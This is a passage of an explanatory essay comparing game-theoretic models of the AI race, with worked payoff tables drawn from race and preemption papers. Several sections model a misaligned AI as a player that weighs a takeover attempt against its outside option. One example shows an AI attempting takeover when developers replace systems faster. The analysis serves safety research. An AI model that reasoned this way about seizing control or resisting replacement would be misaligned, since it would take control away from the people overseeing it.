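# Misaligned AI in strategic models: a probability of disaster or a player with its own aims

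## Where misalignment can enter a strategic model

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide. Researchers use it to study competition among the companies and governments that develop advanced AI, including whether rivals will neglect safety to get ahead and whether they could keep an agreement to slow down. Such a model has to include the danger that gives developers a reason to work on safety. Much of that danger comes from misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers do not want. Most modellers represent it as a probability of disaster, while a smaller group makes the AI a player in the game, with its own aims and decisions.

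The probability models have roots in economics. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds on work from the late 1970s and 1980s on patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to an invention. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that standard investment theory caps a firm's loss on a failed project at the money it put in. An AI disaster, by contrast, would also harm the firm's rivals and everyone else.

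### Two developers, two actions

In an encyclopedia entry, the economist Eric van Damme defines a game as a situation in which several decision-makers, called players, have their own objectives and jointly determine the outcome. Each player has a set of actions, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, a number representing how highly that player ranks the outcome.

In this example, two AI developers, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race (develop at full speed) or pace (hold development back so that safety work can keep up). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which uses them for two arrested robbers deciding whether to confess.

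| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. (A strategy is a full plan of action. Each developer moves only once here, so its strategy is just the choice to race or pace.) Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by switching to racing.

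Talking beforehand does not help if nobody can enforce what A and B agree. Letting B watch A move first does not help either. If A paced, B would race to get 4 instead of 3. A would foresee this and race.

Suppose we change one payoff so that a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an AI built by cutting corners is dangerous to own.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
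| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A now does best to pace too, which gives it 3 rather than 2. If B races, A should still race. The game has two equilibria, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and both developers prefer mutual pacing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's fable about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and gives "assurance" as another name. Doubt about the other side can keep a developer from pacing. If A thinks B will pace with probability *x*, pacing is worth 3*x* to A on average and racing is worth 2 for certain, so A paces only if *x* is above two thirds. A developer that had no idea what its rival would do, and gave each choice a probability of one half, would race.

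Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each to have good evidence that the other is pacing. The number that determines which game they are in depends on how the model handles the danger from AI, and a modeller who gets it wrong will recommend the wrong remedy.

### What misalignment is

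Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system with goals other than the ones intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment a little more broadly than the definition above, to include conflict with the intentions of users or society. Misalignment alone does not produce a disaster. According to the same report, people lose control of an AI only if it is also capable of undermining human control, has a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

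*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates misalignment from mistakes, which can also cause harm. An AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. An AI is misaligned if it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" is used loosely to cover instinctive biases picked up in training as well as deliberate deception. The paper attributes mistakes to the complexity of the real world and misalignment to the AI being an adversary. This distinction matters to a modeller because an adversary may behave differently when plans change, while a transmission line burns out at the same rate whatever anyone plans to do about it.

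### Three ways to write the danger down

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who wants to cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff from which rocks sometimes fall, with a 10% chance of death, and one is full of cobras, with a 20% chance. The risk at each bridge stays the same whatever the traveller intends, because rocks and cobras don't try to anticipate anyone. If the traveller is instead a fugitive, with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank, the danger at each bridge also depends on where the pursuer expects the fugitive to cross, and the safe bridge may be the worst choice. We could add a storm that might kill anyone who crosses, whichever bridge they use. Models of AI competition can treat misalignment like the storm, as a risk that is the same whatever the players choose, like the rocks, as a risk that depends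 on their choices, or like the pursuer, as a player that tries to anticipate those choices.

The storm corresponds to a constant probability of disaster, *p*. Let *v* be what a developer gets from some action if no disaster happens, and let *D* be its loss if one does. The action is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *pD*. Compare racing with pacing and the term *pD* drops out, since it is the same for both:

(1 − *p*)(*v*<sub>race</sub> − *v*<sub>pace</sub>)

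A larger *p* shrinks the gap between the two actions' payoffs but cannot reverse it. With a 10% chance of a disaster worth 0, the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the first table become 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Pure examples of this approach are hard to find. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes close because its catastrophe term is identical in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying.

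Most race models represent misalignment with a risk function, a fixed rule that turns the developers' choices into a probability of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a winning team with safety level *s*, between 0 and 1, causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two states a choice between pausing, with maximum safety, and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how far AI capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady pace.

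The chance of disaster in these models depends on the teams' choices. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions, and the model is meant to predict how far teams will cut them. The rule that sets the chance at 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, is assumed. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 faces a 30% chance of disaster, whatever the AI might gain or lose by causing one.

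A risk function can change the type of game, which a constant probability cannot do. The drop from 4 to 2 in the second table follows if racing alone brings an even chance of a disaster worth 0. To be consistent, the same even chance should also apply when both developers race, which cuts that payoff from 2 to 1. The result is still an assurance game, but mutual pacing is somewhat easier to reach because A now paces if it thinks B is more likely to pace than to race.

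A strategic model can make the AI itself a player with its own aims. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein built one of the first formal games of this kind, between humanity and AI, in 2024. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) represents alignment as the weight on the human payoff in the AI's own payoff.

Game theory can assign payoffs to an AI without making a claim about its inner life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists want the theory to apply equally to a person, a bee, a firm or a country. On their reading, a player's payoffs just describe whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, and a "choice" requires only that another action was available. Whether AI systems behave consistently enough for this description to be useful is a separate, empirical question.

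In the simplest version the AI has one decision: whether to make a takeover attempt, that is, to try to seize lasting control against its developers' will. Let *q* be the probability that an attempt succeeds, *G* the AI's payoff from success and *F* its payoff from failure. Let *O* be its outside option, what it expects to get if it makes no attempt. The AI attempts a takeover when

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *O*

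Safety work can change more than one term in this inequality. Better monitoring lowers *q*, and better training may change the payoffs so that the AI has less to gain from success. A risk function combines these effects into a single quantity called safety. The AI-as-player model keeps them separate but requires more assumptions, since the modeller has to supply *G*, *F* and *O*, which nobody has measured.

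### When the rule moves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the AI, failure 0 and the outside option 3. The AI then makes an attempt whenever its chance of success is above 30%. At a 60% chance it tries, and the probability of disaster is 60%. Safety work that brings the chance down to 40% brings the probability of disaster down to 40% as well. At 20% the AI no longer tries, and the probability falls to zero. Someone who knew nothing about the AI's decision could write all this down as a risk function, with safety effort on one axis and disaster on the other, and it would be correct. (If the developers were unsure of the AI's payoffs, the sudden drop to zero would become a smooth slope and look even more like an ordinary risk function.)

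Then the developers decide to replace their systems more quickly, and the AI's outside option falls from 3 to 1. Safety effort has not changed, and an attempt would still succeed 20% of the time. The expected payoff from an attempt is therefore still 2 (20% of 10), but this is now better than the outside option, so the AI makes the attempt. The probability of disaster rises from zero to 20%, but the risk function still gives zero because it does not include the outside option.

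The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this objection to the way economists judged policy. Their models relied on relationships found in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Those relationships came from the decisions of people and firms, who would decide differently once they understood that the policy had changed. A model could therefore forecast well while policy stayed the same and still be useless for choosing a new one.

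Race modellers have no record of disasters to fit, because no AI takeover has happened. They assume their risk functions or take them from expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The same worry applies here. A researcher who answers such a survey presumably assumes that companies will train, monitor and replace their systems in a certain way, and the modeller then applies the answer to a world in which governments have changed those practices.

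Risk functions still look like the right tool for mistakes, where there is no adversary, and they can also be exactly right for misalignment. If the AI's decision depends only on how much safety work the developers do, the modeller can solve for that decision at each level of effort and write the answer down as a risk function without losing anything. The two approaches give different results only when a policy affects a factor in the AI's decision that the risk function leaves out, as the faster replacement of systems did above. It is not obvious in advance how often that happens with the policies people actually propose. The question is therefore which advice on safety investment and on cooperation between developers depends on whether the modeller uses a risk function or makes the AI a player.

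## Disaster as a probability: the one-shot race between developers

A risk-function model assumes only that an AI built with fewer precautions is more likely to cause a disaster, so it can be used without a theory of what the AI wants. People can accept this assumption while disagreeing about nearly everything else in AI safety. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly take this approach in their 2013 paper, which many later race models build on. They mention research into giving AI human-compatible values, but decline to go that far and instead assume "a definite probability of an AI-related disaster".

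The assumption makes it easy to isolate the developers' incentives. If the rule that sets the probability of disaster for a given level of precaution stays the same while the modeller adds a rival or reveals hidden information, any change in the risk must come from how the developers respond. One rule can also represent several dangers at once. RAND, an American policy research organisation, wanted a "mathematically neutral model" of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Its list of risks includes uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. An official who doubts that an AI would ever turn on its developers can still use such a model to compare strategies.

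Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested parts of the theory on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. A setback hurt only the player who had taken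 the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that everyone shares. It does suggest that modellers should worry about how strongly real developers respond to the size of a risk, since modellers calculate equilibria by assuming that developers respond exactly as the payoffs dictate.

AI companies face the kind of pressure these models describe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic, long seen as the most safety-focused of the large AI developers, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk.

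### The rules of the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The teams choose only once, all at the same time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can respond to each other over time, classes this as a static game.

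The winner then switches on its AI, with the 1 − *s* chance of disaster described earlier. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of itself. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* = 1.

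The size of *μ* determines how much a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, differences in capability will usually be larger than that. If *μ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully cautious rival, however capable the rival is.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. They look for an equilibrium in which every team chooses the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*, since all the teams are in the same position.

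To find that *s*, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the cut brings an expected benefit of *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

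*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

This holds when *μ* is below *en*. When *μ* is at least *en*, teams gain too little from cutting corners, so every team chooses full safety, *s* = 1. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and so has less reason to care about the safety of an AI it will probably never switch on.

With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If one team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by two thirds of a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.75, so the expected gain is 0.005. The cut would also lower the value of winning by 0.01, and the team already had an even chance of winning, so the expected loss is also 0.005.

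### When teams learn their own capability

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it can adjust its safety to its capability. The equilibrium is therefore a rule *s*(*x*) that gives a safety level for each capability *x*. Under this rule, a more capable team has a higher score, so the most capable team wins. With two teams, a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/*μ*, and the added risk from a small safety cut of *ε* lowers its expected payoff by *εx*/*μ*.

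The benefit takes a little more work. More capable teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which squeezes the scores closer together than the capabilities. If safety rises by *k* for each unit of capability, a cut of *ε* lets a team overtake rivals up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) more capable than itself. That is worth *εse*/((1 − *k*)*μ*). Setting benefit equal to cost gives *se*/(1 − *k*) = *x*, and putting *s* = *kx* into this gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams the same reasoning gives

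*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. In the example, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The most capable team possible, at 1.5, chooses 0.75, which is the level everyone chose in ignorance. Every other team chooses less. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5, and the risk of disaster doubles to 50%.

A weak team that knows it is weak expects to lose the race, so it risks little by cutting precautions. The strongest possible team does not make up for this by taking extra care. It is now certain to win, which doubles its expected loss from a cut, but the squeezed scores mean that a small cut also overtakes twice as many rivals as before, so its level of precaution stays the same.

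### When everyone can see everyone

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on *Δ*, the gap in capability between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own to *s* − *Δ*, which is then the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

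Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, enmity is at its maximum, and each team knows the other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.75 and run a 25% risk. If the runner-up's capability is 0.4 instead, the leader knows it is safely ahead and takes every precaution, whereas without that knowledge it would still run the 25% risk. Public knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk with public knowledge is 51.9%, slightly higher than when each team knows only its own capability.

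The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this race and to two variants, all with *μ* = 1.5.

| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Nearly all the added risk comes from teams learning about themselves. Learning about rivals as well adds less than two percentage points in the first row, and reduces the risk when enmity is lower. The paper's abstract states without qualification that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but this doesn't always hold under the paper's own formulas. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception later, explaining that public information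 can be safer than private when both enmity and *μ* are low.

### Adding luck

In this race the highest score always wins, so even the smallest lead settles the matter. That is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two competing states but give the one with the lower score some chance of winning. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability

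1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and over 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the public-information version turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on how much luck matters. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters little, two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities drop their precautions because a small cut in safety almost guarantees victory. That reward shrinks quickly as luck matters more, and both states become careful again. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners, and their behaviour changes more slowly.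 Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of *m*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public, and the two countries were nearly level, so it started a race that President Eisenhower had not previously made a priority. These cases help explain the mechanism but hardly test it, because the authors chose one example for each combination of gap and information. The missile race also differs from the model because its danger was war, whereas the model is about a technology that fails when its owner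 first uses it.

The atomic bomb fits the model better. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once the path to a bomb became clearer, the Americans grew secretive and spent far more to move faster. They went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this shift as a rise in decisiveness, which makes a race more dangerous in their model.

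They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This is more realistic, since several companies already run powerful AI systems side by side. If the overall chance of success depends equally on the safety levels of winner and loser, their formula halves each team's safety from 0.75 to 0.375 in the two-team race with no information and no luck. The risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. Each team's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now determine only half of the danger it faces if it wins.

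### How many rivals are too many?

The table shows the risk rising as the number of teams goes from two to five, but this does not always happen in the original model. With *μ* = 5, enmity of 0.5 and private information, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further and makes two rivals the worst case. His players choose how far to loosen the restraints on a technology. Looser restraints make it stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restraints. A more cautious player gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium every player matches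 the most reckless one. How low the risk can go then depends only on the player that values winning most. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a milder effect, in which a state that cares greatly about disasters still takes fewer precautions when its rival cares less.

In one of Polborn's examples, the risk rises linearly as players loosen their restraints, and every player considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. A parameter *α* sets how much strength affects who wins. At *α* = 3, a player twice as strong as its single rival wins eight times out of nine. In the safest equilibrium, two players run a 6.7% risk of catastrophe at *α* = 3 and about 42% at *α* = 30, where a slight advantage nearly always wins, although they fear catastrophe equally in both cases. With five players and *α* = 3, the risk in the safest equilibrium is under 5%. An extra rival makes it less likely that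 a small increase in strength will decide the winner, so each player has less to gain from recklessness. Each still has as much to lose, because a catastrophe would kill it however many rivals it had. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, because a player whose rivals have dropped all restraint gains nothing by keeping its own.

A year later, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, resources move from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does. In the 2025 model, players had no budget to divide, because the only drawback of restraints was lost strength.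 Which model applies to a new AI company presumably depends on whether it brings in new money and researchers or takes them from existing companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which reaching AGI changes from a gain to a loss, on average, for the firm that reaches it, yet firms keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work. A firm that drops out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

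The same critical number of firms determines whether more resources per firm raise or lower the danger, though AGI arrives sooner either way. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can work on safety as well as speed. Government limits on computing power, one of the more popular proposals for regulating AI, might therefore increase the risk in such an industry.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm in this model convincingly commits itself to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, by contrast, a developer that slowed down was exploited by its rival. The difference matters for companies considering unilateral promises, though these work only if rivals believe them.

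Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also lead them to delay and let their rivals do the risky experimenting. If firms are delaying, reducing their number to prevent early deployment could be a mistaken remedy.

### The advice, and the steps that leave out the AI

Reducing enmity has the broadest support. It lowers the risk in all three information conditions that Armstrong and colleagues study, and it never makes states less careful in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the table, halving enmity removes the risk for two teams with no information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

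The case for fewer teams is more mixed. A single developer has nobody to race, and Armstrong and colleagues, like Polborn, would expect it to be more careful than two rivals. But going from five developers to three reduces the risk if they share a fixed pool of resources, and may increase it on Polborn's assumptions.

Whether teams should share information depends on how close the race is and how much luck it involves, and a government may not know either. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know when *μ* and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A policy of secrecy could therefore raise enmity and increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

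All this advice comes from calculations in which the AI makes no decisions. If it did make decisions, teams would still be tempted to cut corners, because the benefit of cutting safety, *εse*/*μ*, depends on what the teams want and how close they are. The formula for the loss, *ε*/*n*, might not hold, because it assumes that each small cut in safety adds an equally small amount of danger. That assumption fails for an AI that attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is above 30%, as in the earlier example. If that chance is 1 − *s*, a team could reduce its safety from 0.75 to 0.70 without adding any danger, but the next small cut would bring a 30% risk at once.

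The results on information assume that only developers learn from it. If capabilities become public and the leader responds by dropping its precautions, its AI might also learn that the precautions are gone and decide that this is a good time to act. Measures that reduce enmity would also need re-examining, because a joint project could change how long developers keep each system in use, and therefore what an AI can expect if it does nothing.

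Polborn's most striking result, that a cautious player loosens its restraints, also depends on how the danger arises. His introduction describes an AI that might decide it would be better off without humanity, but his model represents that decision as a fixed, unknown threshold, like the temperature at which a nuclear explosion might have ignited the atmosphere. The cautious player loosens its restraints because only the most reckless player's choice affects the chance of crossing the threshold. If each developer's AI decided separately whether to attempt a takeover, a cautious developer's own system could still add to the danger, so that developer would have a reason to keep its restraints in place.

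## Disaster as a probability: when shared danger slows a race

Real developers, unlike the teams in a one-shot race, can watch each other and change speed, so a firm that fears a disaster might slow down in the hope that its rival will too. Several models published since 2025 test whether a shared danger is enough to restrain both rivals. Their results differ widely, and the AI makes no decisions in any of them.

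### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot influence.

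Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not yet struck. The hazard either stays constant or rises with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the leader's existing capability stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

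Until a disaster happens, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA<sub>i</sub>* − *βA<sub>j</sub>*)

where *A<sub>i</sub>* is its own capability and *A<sub>j</sub>* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They care only about profits, so the wider harm from a disaster does not restrain them.

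### When pacing pays, and when firms do it

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, future profits are discounted at rate *r*, and both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* but they face the hazard. For each unit of current annual profit, the two plans are worth

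pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing, so both firms do at least as well by pacing if the hazard is 5% a year or more.

This calculation only compares two plans the firms might follow together. To find out whether they would follow either one, we have to consider what each firm could gain by acting alone.

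Pacing can last only if its payoff is at least as high as the payoff from joint racing. Either firm can abandon pacing and race forever, and because its rival can develop no faster than it does, it would get at least the joint-racing payoff. When pacing has the higher payoff, it can last because a rival that sees the other firm start racing can race too before that firm builds a useful lead. With a constant hazard, the two payoffs are equal at 5%, so this is also the lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium.

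Racing can remain an equilibrium at much higher hazards. If a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it can slow to speed *g* and avoid the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing reduces its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α* and removes a hazard of *λ*. The rival grows equally fast in both cases, so *β* does not matter. The leader keeps racing as long as *λ* is no higher than (1 − *g*)*α*.

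With *α* at 0.3, *β* at 0.2 and *g* at 0.5, the results are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 5% a year** | Racing only |
| **5% to 15% a year** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 15% a year** | Pacing only |

The middle region is an assurance game, in which both firms would prefer to pace but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. The region's width is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. At a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing is worth 5 times.

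The table covers strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, but firms could also respond to what happened earlier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that even then, low danger forces perpetual racing, but only if firms discount the future heavily enough. In this example the discount rate would have to exceed 125% a year, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary companies.

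When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Faster safety progress favours pacing. Patience also favours pacing, because the worst danger comes late in a race.

Firms can also wait too long to slow down. Suppose two equally capable firms are already above the threshold, with the 10% hazard and 20% discount rate. They would have to pause, and live with the danger, until safety caught up. If they are more than about 1.2 years of full-speed development ahead of safety, the pause would last over 2.3 years, and racing on is worth more to them. They could have paced indefinitely if they had started at the threshold.

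### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Pacing depends on each firm responding quickly if its rival cheats, which it can't do if the rival hides its progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A firm that races in secret for *L* years builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react.

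In the example with a 10% hazard, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about four years. At 6%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, they can sustain it with a lag of up to about eight months. Above 15%, they can sustain it with any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody could respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work.

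This advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals can make a close race more dangerous. But in a one-shot race, teams can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety, not to enforce a deal.

In the model, a hidden system causes no harm until its developer deploys it. This assumption fits some dangers better than others. A misaligned AI could do harm while its developer was still using it internally, so a long lag might be more dangerous than the model implies.

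### A disaster whose size makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Let *V* be the value of an aligned AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *π* the probability that it is aligned. If it is misaligned, each state loses *D*, whoever deployed it. In the winner-takes-all version, the payoffs are

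deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term cancels out, as noted earlier, so going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 1, *π* is one half and *D* is 10. Deploying first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than 2, but it is better than having no AGI only if AGI is worth more than 12. If the value is 6, the state that deploys first gets −3 and the other gets −5, while both would get 0 if neither deployed. The paper calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region" because states there deploy at an expected loss. Raising *D* to 100 extends the region to 102 but doesn't make states more careful, because the lower threshold stays at 2.

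A state that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, it would deploy an AGI of any positive value, since going first also prevents the rival from deploying a system the state considers more dangerous. In this case, a larger potential disaster makes the state deploy sooner.

The proposed remedies change the payoffs directly. One is to make the state that deploys first share the prize. With the original numbers, the other state would need to receive about 45% of it for the two to stop deploying earlier than is best for them jointly. Another is to make the first state post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The required sum is twice *D*, and the paper concedes that nobody could post that much if the disaster were global ruin. The paper also predicts that a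 smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

### What holding back achieves

The two models give different results because they are built on different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In the suicide-region model, a state compares going first with coming second, on the assumption that somebody will deploy, so waiting cannot make the world safer. The model includes a formula in which longer research makes AGI safer, but a state that waits gains nothing from it because its rival deploys at that same moment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the danger, and its rival may slow down too.

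We can vary this assumption directly. Suppose that if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway with probability *y*, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Waiting is then worth −*y*(1 − *π*)*D*, so a state deploys when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

The table shows how valuable AGI must be before a state deploys it, again with *I* at 1 and *π* at one half.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
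|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 2 | 2 |
| **90%** | 3 | 12 |
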